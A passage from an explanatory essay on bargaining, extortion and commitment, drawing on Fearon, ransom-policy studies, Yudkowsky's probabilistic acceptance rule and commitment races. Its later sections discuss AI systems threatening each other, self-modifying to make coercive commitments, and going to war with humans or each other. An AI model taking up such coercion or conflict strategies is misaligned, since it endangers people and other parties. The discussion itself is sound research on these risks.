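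If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, A might let it have the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. But from next year A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the territory. B will then keep 0.1 a year, worth 0.9 in total, so waiting is worth at most 1.9. B therefore attacks, even though war is worth only 4 to each side and a permanent even split would be worth 5. A would like to promise an even split, but next year it will gain by breaking the promise. Fearon offers this model as an account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept.

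An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If A in the first example wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks the greater danger is that first-strike advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

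Fearon's third cause is a prize that can't be divided. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was about which prince should take the Spanish throne, which two princes can't share. He finds this cause less convincing than the others because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the first example, a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is more than either expects from war. However, if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still fight for an expected 0.3. Something has to hold the loser to the result, so the indivisible prize becomes another problem of keeping promises.

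We can't tell from these causes which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Gaining by binding oneself

Binding oneself can make peace possible, but it can also help one get a larger share. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer may become stronger by giving up some of its own options.

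In the first example, A could publicly bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.69. B would then have to choose between 0.31 and a war worth 0.3, so it would give in. A penalty for backing down would be enough to bind A, even if backing down remained possible. If A arranges to forfeit 0.2 whenever it accepts less than 0.69, a share of 0.6 is worth only 0.4 to it, and it prefers war. The penalty works on A as Nesov's contract works on an agent facing Omega, except that A uses it to extract a concession.

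B can use the same tactic by binding itself to fight unless it keeps 0.49. If both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 1.18 and they go to war. These are causal commitments, so CDT agents can make them too.

### Do governments deter kidnappers by refusing to pay?

Kidnapping for ransom offers a human test of the argument for never paying, because some governments have announced in advance that they will refuse to pay. The American policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) reviews what has happened since and finds little historical evidence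 that the policy reduces kidnappings.

A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, along with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain top the list even though they have the clearest policies of refusing to pay ransoms. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places. They also don't show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if the US government had paid.

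Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate that missing number. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with a group of ten countries that reportedly pay. Their statistical model tracks the rate of kidnappings over time and allows for sudden changes at dates estimated from the data. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent. On these estimates, Americans and Britons would have been kidnapped far more often if their governments had made concessions.

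Jenkins also reviews two studies with contrary findings. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center (2015) examined jihadist kidnappings and found little sign that kidnappers chose victims by nationality. They found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accuses France of paying ransoms. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of the think tank New America (2017) studied 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

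Jenkins says that reconciling these findings will take further work. The findings may differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues ask whether successful negotiations lead to more kidnappings later, while the other two teams ask whether kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay. If kidnappers take anyone they can reach, a ransom for a French hostage could encourage kidnappings of Americans too. Refusal would then be a public good, as in the small game. Geography could also explain some of the estimated effect of paying. Al Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa after 2001, and Europeans there were easier to find than Americans.

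The policies are also less strict in practice than on paper. In the data that Brandt and colleagues used, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8 per cent for the ten countries that reportedly pay. The American government lets families and companies pay, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. By the formula for when a threat is worth making, a 10.7 per cent chance of payment is enough for any kidnapper who would lose less than about 12 per cent of the ransom if the negotiation failed. So we can't infer from these data what would happen if a target never paid and every kidnapper knew it.

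Some kidnappers wouldn't care even then, because they may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill their hostages and blame the government. A group that gains more from killing an American than it loses by giving up a captive is like the unresponsive threateners in the small game, and refusing to pay it deters nobody.

Refusing jihadist kidnappers' demands puts hostages in much greater danger. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Western hostages. Mellon and his colleagues found that eight in ten hostages from the European Union came home from jihadist captivity, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons did.

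A policy of refusing ransoms can deter some kidnappings and still leave more hostages dead. As a rough calculation, suppose that paying would raise the number of American hostages from 100 to 187, using the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. If the United States refused, 47 of the 100 would be killed. Paying would lead to fewer deaths if it reduced the share of hostages killed to below 25 per cent. Whether it would is uncertain, because jihadists are especially hostile to the United States and might kill many Americans whatever its policy. Ransoms also fund other attacks, so hostage deaths aren't the only consideration.

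Evidence about terrorism in general is just as divided. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) used monthly data on African civil wars and found that rebels who carried out more terror attacks got more invitations to negotiate and more concessions. Abrahms (2011) reviewed studies across several disciplines and concluded that governments tend to become less willing to make concessions as terrorist violence rises. If he is right, terrorists keep attacking governments that already behave much like refusers.

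### What people use instead of updatelessness

People can't show each other their policies in full, and most would find it hard to ignore what they learn after making a plan. But they have other ways to make refusals and threats believable.

Reputation is the most familiar reason to refuse a threat. In the small game, once a firm threat has arrived, refusing leaves the target 7 units worse off than giving in. If each later threat would take 3 units from it, refusing is worthwhile if it prevents at least three of them. Groups sometimes accept terrible losses for this reason. Fearon gives the examples of Finland and the Chechens, who fought much stronger opponents partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate. But a threatener can build a reputation too, and either side may fight a war mainly to impress third parties.

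Anger can make a person refuse even when nobody will hear about it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI, notes that people typically reject unfair offers in one-off experiments, even though accepting would get them more money. Anger works like the vengefulness that Schwarz describes, and its visible signs warn others.

To test how people respond to extortion, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had volunteers play the game repeatedly against either an extortionate or a generous strategy (*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 2014). An extortionate strategy responds to the other player's moves so that its gains above the mutual-defection payoff are a fixed multiple of the other player's. With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual defection gives each player 1, that multiple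 might be three. Someone who always cooperates then averages about 1.9 a round, and the strategy averages about 3.7. The other player's best response is to cooperate fully and accept the inequality.

The volunteers often held back some of their cooperation. As a result, the extortionate strategies earned less than the generous ones, though they still did better than each of their human opponents. In the example, the extortioner loses three units for each unit that a person gives up this way. The experiment is only loosely about extortion in the sense used here, since the strategies make no explicit threats. But it shows that people will give up money to avoid rewarding someone who takes too much, without any updateless reasoning.

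Punishing kidnappers works better than outlawing ransom payments. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins considers arrests and the destruction of kidnapping groups the most powerful factors in reducing kidnappings. Like Bob's retaliation, good policing deters by leaving the threatener worse off.

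Finally, a bargainer can delegate the decision to someone who can't or won't give in. A negotiator may truthfully say she has no authority to offer more, and a president may make a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. Delegation fails if the threatener can turn to someone else. When Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the 1970s, the kidnappers began to target corporations, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

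### Which causes would updateless choice remove?

Some causes of human conflict come from an inability to stick to a good plan, and updateless choice addresses those directly. Other causes would also affect updateless agents.

| Cause of conflict | Effect of updateless choice |
|---|---|
| A growing power will break its promises | Removes it, if the other side can verify the policy |
| Each side gains by striking first | Removes it, if both can verify each other's policies |
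| The prize can't be divided | Mostly removes it, because the loser of a lottery accepts the result |
| One side has private information | Leaves it in most cases |
| Both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands | Leaves it |
| The parties disagree about the baseline | Leaves it |
| Leaders gain from a war that others pay for | Leaves it |

The growing power, A, would like to promise B an even split. If A is updateless, it compares whole policies. Keeping the promise forever is worth 5 to A, while planning to break it is worth 4, because B would foresee this and attack. So A keeps the promise even after it becomes strong enough to demand more. The same reasoning makes an updateless agent accept a lottery it has lost, much as it pays Omega after tails. In both cases the other party has to know what kind of agent it faces. If B can't tell an updateless A from one that merely claims to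 be updateless, B will attack anyway.

Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose that B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only B knows which. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.9 and a strong B with probability 0.3, and war again costs each side 0.1. A's average chance of winning is 0.6, so A values war at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while a strong B values war at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. No single split gives both sides at least as much as they expect from war. According to a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2011), which the Effective Altruism Foundation summarizes, a settlement that avoids war in every case exists only if the costs of war are high enough. Here they would have to add up to at least 0.3.

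Updateless choice could prevent war here. Before B learned its own strength, war was worth only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 to it, so a policy of always accepting 0.4 looked better than fighting. If B still follows that policy after learning that it is strong, there is no war. As before, this depends on the prior, and a B that has always known it is strong would still fight.

B could instead prove its strength. If A knew that its own chance of winning was only 0.3, both sides would prefer any split giving A between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. AI systems might find such proof easier than states do, if they can inspect each other's workings. But Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case where the ability to disclose everything isn't enough to prevent war. One country's army has a weak spot in one of two places. Its opponent won't attack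 either place while it has to guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors who came to measure the army's strength would also discover the weak spot, so a strong country may turn them away and end up at war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals its owner's secrets only to a party whose own device has already committed it to the agreed settlement. Anyone who submits a different device learns nothing and gets punished. They prove that such devices can support any efficient agreement that gives each party at least what it could secure while being punished. CDT agents could use these devices, just as they could use programs that read each other's code, but neither tool determines which agreement the parties will choose.

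AI systems might also lack some of the things that keep people at peace. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that they don't have the credible signs of anger that humans evolved. They may also have a shorter history of dealing with one another. Governments have had centuries to learn how their neighbours respond to threats, while a system that its developer replaces after a few months has little time to build a reputation, unless others treat its successors as the same agent. Even a long record offers little protection when one successful attack could eliminate the other party and so prevent retaliation, as Fearon argues about his gunslingers.

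In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems that are roughly as powerful as they are. He expects both main causes of war to be worse there than between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win, and any bargain could soon be out of date. He adds that human enemies often limit their wars by relying on things they have in common. Each side can spare the other's cities and civilians and expect the same in return, but an AI system may not have any.

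## Refusing unfair offers with a calculated probability

Always refusing hurts the target whenever deterrence fails, so a target may prefer to refuse only often enough that the threatener expects to lose by threatening. Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind, for unfair offers.

### The acceptance rule

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split 10 units with a responder. If the responder refuses the split, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts an offer of 1 because 1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

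Suppose the responder considers 5 each to be fair. It could refuse everything below 5, and a proposer who knew this would offer 5. But Yudkowsky points out in *Ultimatum Game* that two agents with policies like this would get nothing if one thought the fair share was 5 and the other thought it was 4.99. He suggests that the responder accept an offer of *x* below 5 with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*). The proposer keeps 10 − *x* if the responder accepts, so it expects slightly less than 5 from any unfair offer.

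The responder therefore accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6, and an offer of 1 with a probability just under 5/9. Yudkowsky gets these probabilities by raising each fraction to the power 1.01, so that the proposer's expected gain falls a little further with each cut in the offer.

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
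| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

A responder that refused every unfair offer would get nothing in the last four rows.

Yudkowsky had described the rule by 2016, but it became better known through his online novel *planecrash*. In the novel, children in an imaginary society divide 12 sweets and learn to accept a 7:5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7. The essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the lesson with the numbers changed to add up to 10. The children learn that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, and that they refuse so that nobody gains by making unfair offers on purpose, not to retaliate. Refusing some of the time is enough to achieve this.

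The formula doesn't show why 5 is fair. A greedy responder could replace the 5 with a 2. It would then accept an even split only 40 per cent of the time, and would be certain to accept only offers of 8 or more. A proposer who took this policy as given would offer 8. Commenters on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* noticed that responders could push for more than half in this way.

Yudkowsky answers that the proposer can protect itself the same way. If the responder insists on 9, the proposer can offer 9 half the time and 1 otherwise. The responder then expects 4.50, less than it would have got by accepting an even split. Neither side can then gain by claiming more than the other considers fair. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived this solution from a decision theory. The solution takes both agents' ideas of fairness as given.

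Refusing an offer of 4 resembles extortion, because the responder gives up 4 units to deprive the proposer of 6, and its only reason is to influence offers. Whether it is extortion depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no deal, the responder has only declined a trade, since refusal leaves the proposer with 0, as if the two had never met. But the same is true of a responder who insists on 9. The baseline therefore doesn't separate a reasonable demand from a greedy one, so the agents also need an idea of fairness.

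People refuse unfair offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers, so a proposer could expect $4.74, $3.15 and $1.80 respectively. He suggests that this makes sense if some responders are soft. Suppose that most responders accept a $3 offer with probability 0.7, which is worth $4.90 to the proposer, while soft ones accept it with probability 0.9, which is worth $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to remove that advantage.

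### Giving in to threats some of the time

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in 2024. Suppose the threatener gets *n* if it makes no threat, gets *g* if the target gives in, and loses *c* if it carries out the threat after the target refuses. The target should give in with a probability just under (*n* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*), so that the threatener does better on average by not threatening. In the small game, *n* is 0 and this limit equals the one-quarter threshold for profitable threats.

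One of Samin's examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, both lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve with probability 0.97. The first driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 expected from the coin toss.

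The table shows the target's average loss after it receives a threat, if it gives in as often as the rule allows. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threatener could earn $1,000 from her threat but loses $1,000,000 if she carries it out.

| Game | Target gives in with a probability just under | Loss under the rule | Loss if it always refuses | Loss if it always gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | 25% | 8.25 | 10 | 3 |
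| Chicken | 97.1% | 3.83 | 100 | 1 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | $1,998 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Defenders of the rule prefer it to outright refusal because, in Chicken and Mechanical Blackmail, it spares the target nearly all the harm and still leaves the threatener with nothing to gain. The rule also makes deterrence less sensitive to threateners who ignore the target's policy. In Mechanical Blackmail, the share of such threateners at which always paying becomes the better policy rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. In the small game it rises only from 30 to 36 per cent, because carrying out the threat harms the threatener so little that the target still has to refuse three times out of four.

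The rule has a smaller margin of safety than outright refusal. If the target in the small game pays 24 per cent of the time, a threat loses the threatener 0.04 on average, compared with 1 if the target always refuses. A threatener who valued the payment at 3.5 instead of 3 would gain 0.08. A target that is unsure of the figures should therefore give in less often than the formula allows.

The target also has to refuse when the random draw requires it, even though giving in would then be better for the target, and the threatener has to believe that the target will refuse. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who said before his annual review that he would certainly stay if he got the highest rating, stay with 90 per cent probability if he got an average one, and stay with 50 per cent probability if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled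 a ten-sided die in private and stayed. He had offered to let his employer check the roll, but they didn't think it necessary. A threatener would have more reason to suspect that the target would ignore an unwelcome roll, so a target might need a source of random numbers that both can verify.

### An opponent who always demands 9

Suppose the proposer is a machine that always demands 9. A responder that follows the rule accepts with a probability just under 5/9 and averages about 0.56, although it could get 1 by accepting every time. Refusing doesn't change the machine's demand, so the responder loses by following the rule in this encounter and can gain only if the rule deters other proposers.

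The rule may not have to deter many proposers to do better than accepting every offer. Suppose that a share *s* of proposers always demand 9, and the rest adjust their offers to the responder's policy. A responder that accepts everything gets 1 from every proposer. One that follows the rule averages 0.56 × *s* + 5 × (1 − *s*), which is more than 1 if *s* is below 0.9. If it refused every unfair offer, it would average more than 1 only if *s* were below 0.8.

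Yudkowsky thinks the responder should follow the rule even against a simple machine, if it believes somebody designed the machine, because proposers would otherwise turn themselves into simple machines. He makes an exception for nature, since a farmer shouldn't refuse a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain. People seem to draw a similar distinction. In experiments he cites, responders are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

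This defence works only if proposers take the responder's policy into account. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a policy of making fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion solves bargaining only if virtually all agents capable of entering high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the opponent learns of it and chooses the best reply. The second condition fails if the opponent is as firm as the agent using the policy. A commenter under *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who replies that it fixed its offer before hearing whom it would play, and who won't change the offer despite the risk of refusal.

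### When both sides think they are being fair

The rule can also waste a lot when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose each side believes its own fair share is 6 of the 10 at stake. The proposer offers 4 and keeps 6, but the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts with a probability just under 4/6. About a third of deals fail. The proposer expects just under 4 and the responder just under 2.67, whereas an even split would have given them 5 each.

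The proposer could offer 6 and be sure of getting 4. But it believes the responder deserves only 4, so always offering 6 would reward what it sees as an inflated claim. If it applies the rule to its own offers, it offers 6 with a probability just under 4/6, and about a third of deals still fail.

The losses depend on how far apart the two sides are. If each thought it deserved 5.01, only 0.4 per cent of deals would fail, whereas all of them would fail if both sides refused every unfair offer. If each thought it deserved 8, three quarters would fail even under the rule.

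People can easily disagree about what is fair without being greedy. Suppose two people produce 12 units together, and the first puts in 3 units of effort and the second 1. Dividing the product in proportion to effort gives them 9 and 3, while dividing it so that each gains the same amount after subtracting effort, 4 units, gives them 7 and 5. If the first person proposes 9 and 3, and the second believes in equal gains, the second accepts with a probability just under 7/9, so more than one deal in five fails.

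In *planecrash*, the children play until they begin to agree about what is fair, and they refuse fewer offers over time. Agents with conflicting interests can't safely learn this way. If an agent lowers its estimate of its fair share whenever others refuse its offers, they have a reason to refuse more often, but if it never changes its estimate, it keeps losing deals. One critic suspects that the rule might be almost as wasteful as outright refusal when agents bargain over many issues and have no agreed way to measure them.

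A proposer can exploit the rule by haggling unless the responder adjusts it. The proposer could first demand 9, which the responder accepts with a probability of about 5/9, and then offer an even split if refused. The proposer would expect 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 = 7.2, and the responder 2.8. The responder could prevent this by applying the rule only to a final offer, or by treating its first refusal as final. But in real negotiations a party sometimes improves its offer because it has learned something new, and a responder that never considered another offer after refusing would miss the resulting deals.

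A proposer that can turn to another partner is also harder to deter. If it could get 3 from that partner after a refusal, an offer of 4 would be worth 6*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) to it, where *p* is the chance that the responder accepts. To keep that below 5, the responder would have to accept less than two thirds of the time, instead of less than five sixths.

### Two lists that meet

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a procedure in which agents accept a guaranteed but worse deal instead of risking no deal. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he proposed that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in the bargain it considers fair.

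Each agent makes a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both agents and more unfair to the agent that wrote the list. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the list-maker's payoff comes first. The other agent makes a list based on its own idea of fairness, and they settle on an outcome that both can accept.

Suppose the two agents have 200 units to divide, and the second thinks it should get 106. If each step in an agent's list lowers that agent's payoff by 2 and the other's by 1, the two lists meet after six steps. In the table, the first agent's payoff comes first.

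| Steps down | First agent's list | Second agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 100) | (94, 106) |
| 1 | (98, 99) | (93, 104) |
| 2 | (96, 98) | (92, 102) |
| 6 | (88, 94) | (88, 94) |

The agents waste 18 of the 200 units, but they don't fight. The second agent ends up with 94, although it could have had 100 by accepting an even split, so it would have gained nothing by exaggerating its fair share. If the agents' ideas of fairness are too far apart, the lists may never meet. Yudkowsky suggests that each agent should stop its list well before the outcome they would get without cooperating, and fall back on that outcome only as a last resort.

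Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version in a comment, in which each agent decides only what the other gets. The first agent would get 94 and the second would get 100, so they would waste only 6. But the second agent would get its 100 however little it assigned to the first, and other commenters objected that it could then cut the first agent's payoff out of spite or to extract concessions. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent with a more selfish idea of fairness always gets less.

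*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalizes the idea. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the agents pick an outcome from the overlap that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. The post proves that such an outcome exists if the sets satisfy a continuity condition. In one example, two agents in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. An agent that gets less than 1.1 insists that the other get less than 0.8, by a tenth of its own shortfall. Because of their disagreement, they end up with about 0.77 each, nearly a quarter less than they could have had.

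### The opponent who opts out

Both agents have to agree to use the lists. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that a confident aggressor may prefer not to. He imagines an AI system called Friendly that shares human values and one called Clippy that doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind fighting much and is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight.

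Suppose Clippy and Friendly have 10 units to divide, Clippy will demand 8, and a fight would leave both with 0. Clippy thinks Friendly will back down with probability 0.9, so without the lists it expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With the lists, a clash would lead to a poor compromise worth 4 to Clippy instead of a fight. But Friendly would then have less to fear from a clash, and Clippy thinks it would back down with a probability of only 0.4. Clippy would expect 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6, so it opts out of the lists. If Friendly then doesn't back down, they fight.

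Friendly could fix this by promising not to demand more if Clippy takes part than it would have demanded if Clippy had opted out. The chance that Friendly backs down then stays at 0.9, so Clippy expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 and takes part. Friendly also avoids the fight, but gives up any hope of using the lists to improve its bargaining position.

Clippy has to believe the promise, which may be harder than believing an ordinary commitment. Even after reading Friendly's final demand, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Friendly had expected it to opt out. DiGiovanni adds that the repair depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision. For example, Friendly might become more aggressive after all if it took Clippy's willingness to take part as a sign of weakness.

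Agents that can read each other's programs might manage this more easily. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) describe programs that contain a default way of bargaining and a rule for improving on the result. The programs calculate what would happen if everyone bargained by default. They replace that outcome with a better one only if every player's rule selects the same improvement, and otherwise each program bargains by default. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program.

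The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes not having to agree on a fair split as an advantage of this approach. But the players also give up the protection of a fair split, because the programs guarantee each player only the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which may be nothing in a division of 10 units.

### Unknown payoffs and opponents that don't respond

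The rule for threats requires the target to know what the threatener would gain from payment and lose by carrying out the threat. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about these payoffs to refuse. A threatener has good reason to mislead the target about them. Suppose the threatener in the small game would lose only 1 by carrying out the threat, but convinces the target that the loss would be 9. The target would then think it safe to pay up to 75 per cent of the time. If it paid 74 per cent of the time, the threatener would gain 0.74 × 3 − 0.26 × 1 = 1.96 on average. A target that can't verify the threatener's losses should therefore assume that they are low, which brings it close to always refusing.

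The agent must also check whether a threat is extortion. A bank wants to repossess a house after missed mortgage payments whatever the owner's policy is, so an owner who refused to pay on principle would lose the house without deterring anyone.

Samin originally wrote that a target should respond in the same way to a stone with "Threat" written on it. A critic answered that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should swerve, even without knowing the boulder's payoffs. Samin replied that he had used "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. Drivers should swerve to avoid natural boulders, since swerving doesn't attract more of them, but not boulders that somebody sends to make them swerve.

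This answer works if drivers can tell natural boulders from sent ones, and senders will try to prevent that. Suppose that a driver loses 1 by swerving and 100 in a collision, while a sender gains 1 from a swerve and loses 10 from a collision. If the driver swerves only 90 per cent of the time, the sender expects to lose 0.1 and so sends no boulder. But the driver then loses 10.9 on average to each natural boulder instead of 1. The driver should accept this loss only if always swerving would attract about ten disguised boulders for every natural one.

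Someone can also send a messenger who, like a boulder, can't be bargained with. Companies often have customers deal with employees who have no authority to change the terms, so that arguing with them is useless. Defenders of the rule reply that the target should consider who sent the employee and stands to gain. If the target can identify that party, it has no reason to treat the employee as a force of nature. Otherwise, it has to estimate how many such messengers its own policy attracts, and it may have only its prior to base that estimate on.

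## Two updateless agents that each commit first

A driver who can't tell natural boulders from sent ones has to rely on a prior, but the boulder has no policy. When two updateless agents meet, each has chosen its policy from its own prior, and both can reason correctly and still do badly. This is the main reason several researchers think the case for bargaining without extortion is overstated.

### Chicken without looking

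A milder game of Chicken than Samin's still shows the problem. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choices are listed on the left.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Dare | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent swerves with probability *q*, daring is worth 3*q* and swerving is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Daring is better when *q* is above one half. Suppose each agent's prior probability that the other will swerve is 0.6. Each expects 1.8 from daring and 1.6 from swerving, so both dare and get 0, when they would have got 2 each if both had swerved.

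The priors can be reasonable. If 60 per cent of the agents in a large population swerve, an agent that always dares averages 1.8, even though two in five of its encounters end in a crash. But if all the agents hold this prior and do the same calculation, they all dare, which makes the prior false. An agent that updates would notice the crashes and begin to swerve, but an updateless agent would do so only if its original policy prescribed swerving after such crashes.

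The agents crash only if both are optimistic, so a disagreement between their priors doesn't by itself cause a crash. If one agent's prior is 0.4 and the other's is 0.6, the first swerves and gets 1, and the second dares and gets 3.

Either agent could try to avoid the crash by finding out what the other will do and choosing the best reply, but an opponent that foresees this will dare, and the agent will swerve and get 1. If the agent dares whatever the other does, an opponent that predicts this and chooses the best reply will swerve, and the agent will get 3. A target that refuses every threat benefits in the same way.

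A commenter on LessWrong illustrated the difficulty with the game of Chicken. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver can prevent this by wearing a blindfold, because throwing away the wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, both keep their wheels, but each has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

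In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents each protect their bargaining power by not letting their demand depend on the other's. This puts them back in the simultaneous game, where each has a reason to dare if it thinks the other will probably swerve.

Choosing policies instead of single acts doesn't remove the problem. A firm agent dares whatever the other does, while a flexible agent swerves against both firm and flexible agents. Two flexible agents get 2 each, and two firm agents get 0 each. When a firm agent meets a flexible one, the firm agent gets 3 and the flexible one gets 1. The choice between policies therefore has the same payoffs as Chicken. A firm threatener and a firm target can clash in the same way, but here both agents get the worst possible payoff even though neither is an extortionist.

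### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described the general problem, which people had been discussing since 2009. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up. If two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

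Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it binds itself, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without having thought about its opponent may come before one that committed on Monday after predicting its opponent in detail.

Kokotajlo thinks this pressures agents to become updateless as soon as possible, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. But an agent that becomes updateless early has had little time to think about what it is committing to.

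In his example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, get nothing if they don't agree, and B can't use more than 5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 6.67 of a possible 10 and B receives 3.33 of a possible 5. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11.67. Each agent sees the other's demand as bullying and punishes it, although neither meant to exploit the other.

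Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might not foresee this before they commit. They would be better off collectively if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. They might therefore commit before they are as wise as people are now, at least in the ways that matter.

Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to make devastating commitments. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its code. Other systems might also find its threats more credible, and it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held when he published them, but by September 2020 he considered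 the problem one of the most important to think about.

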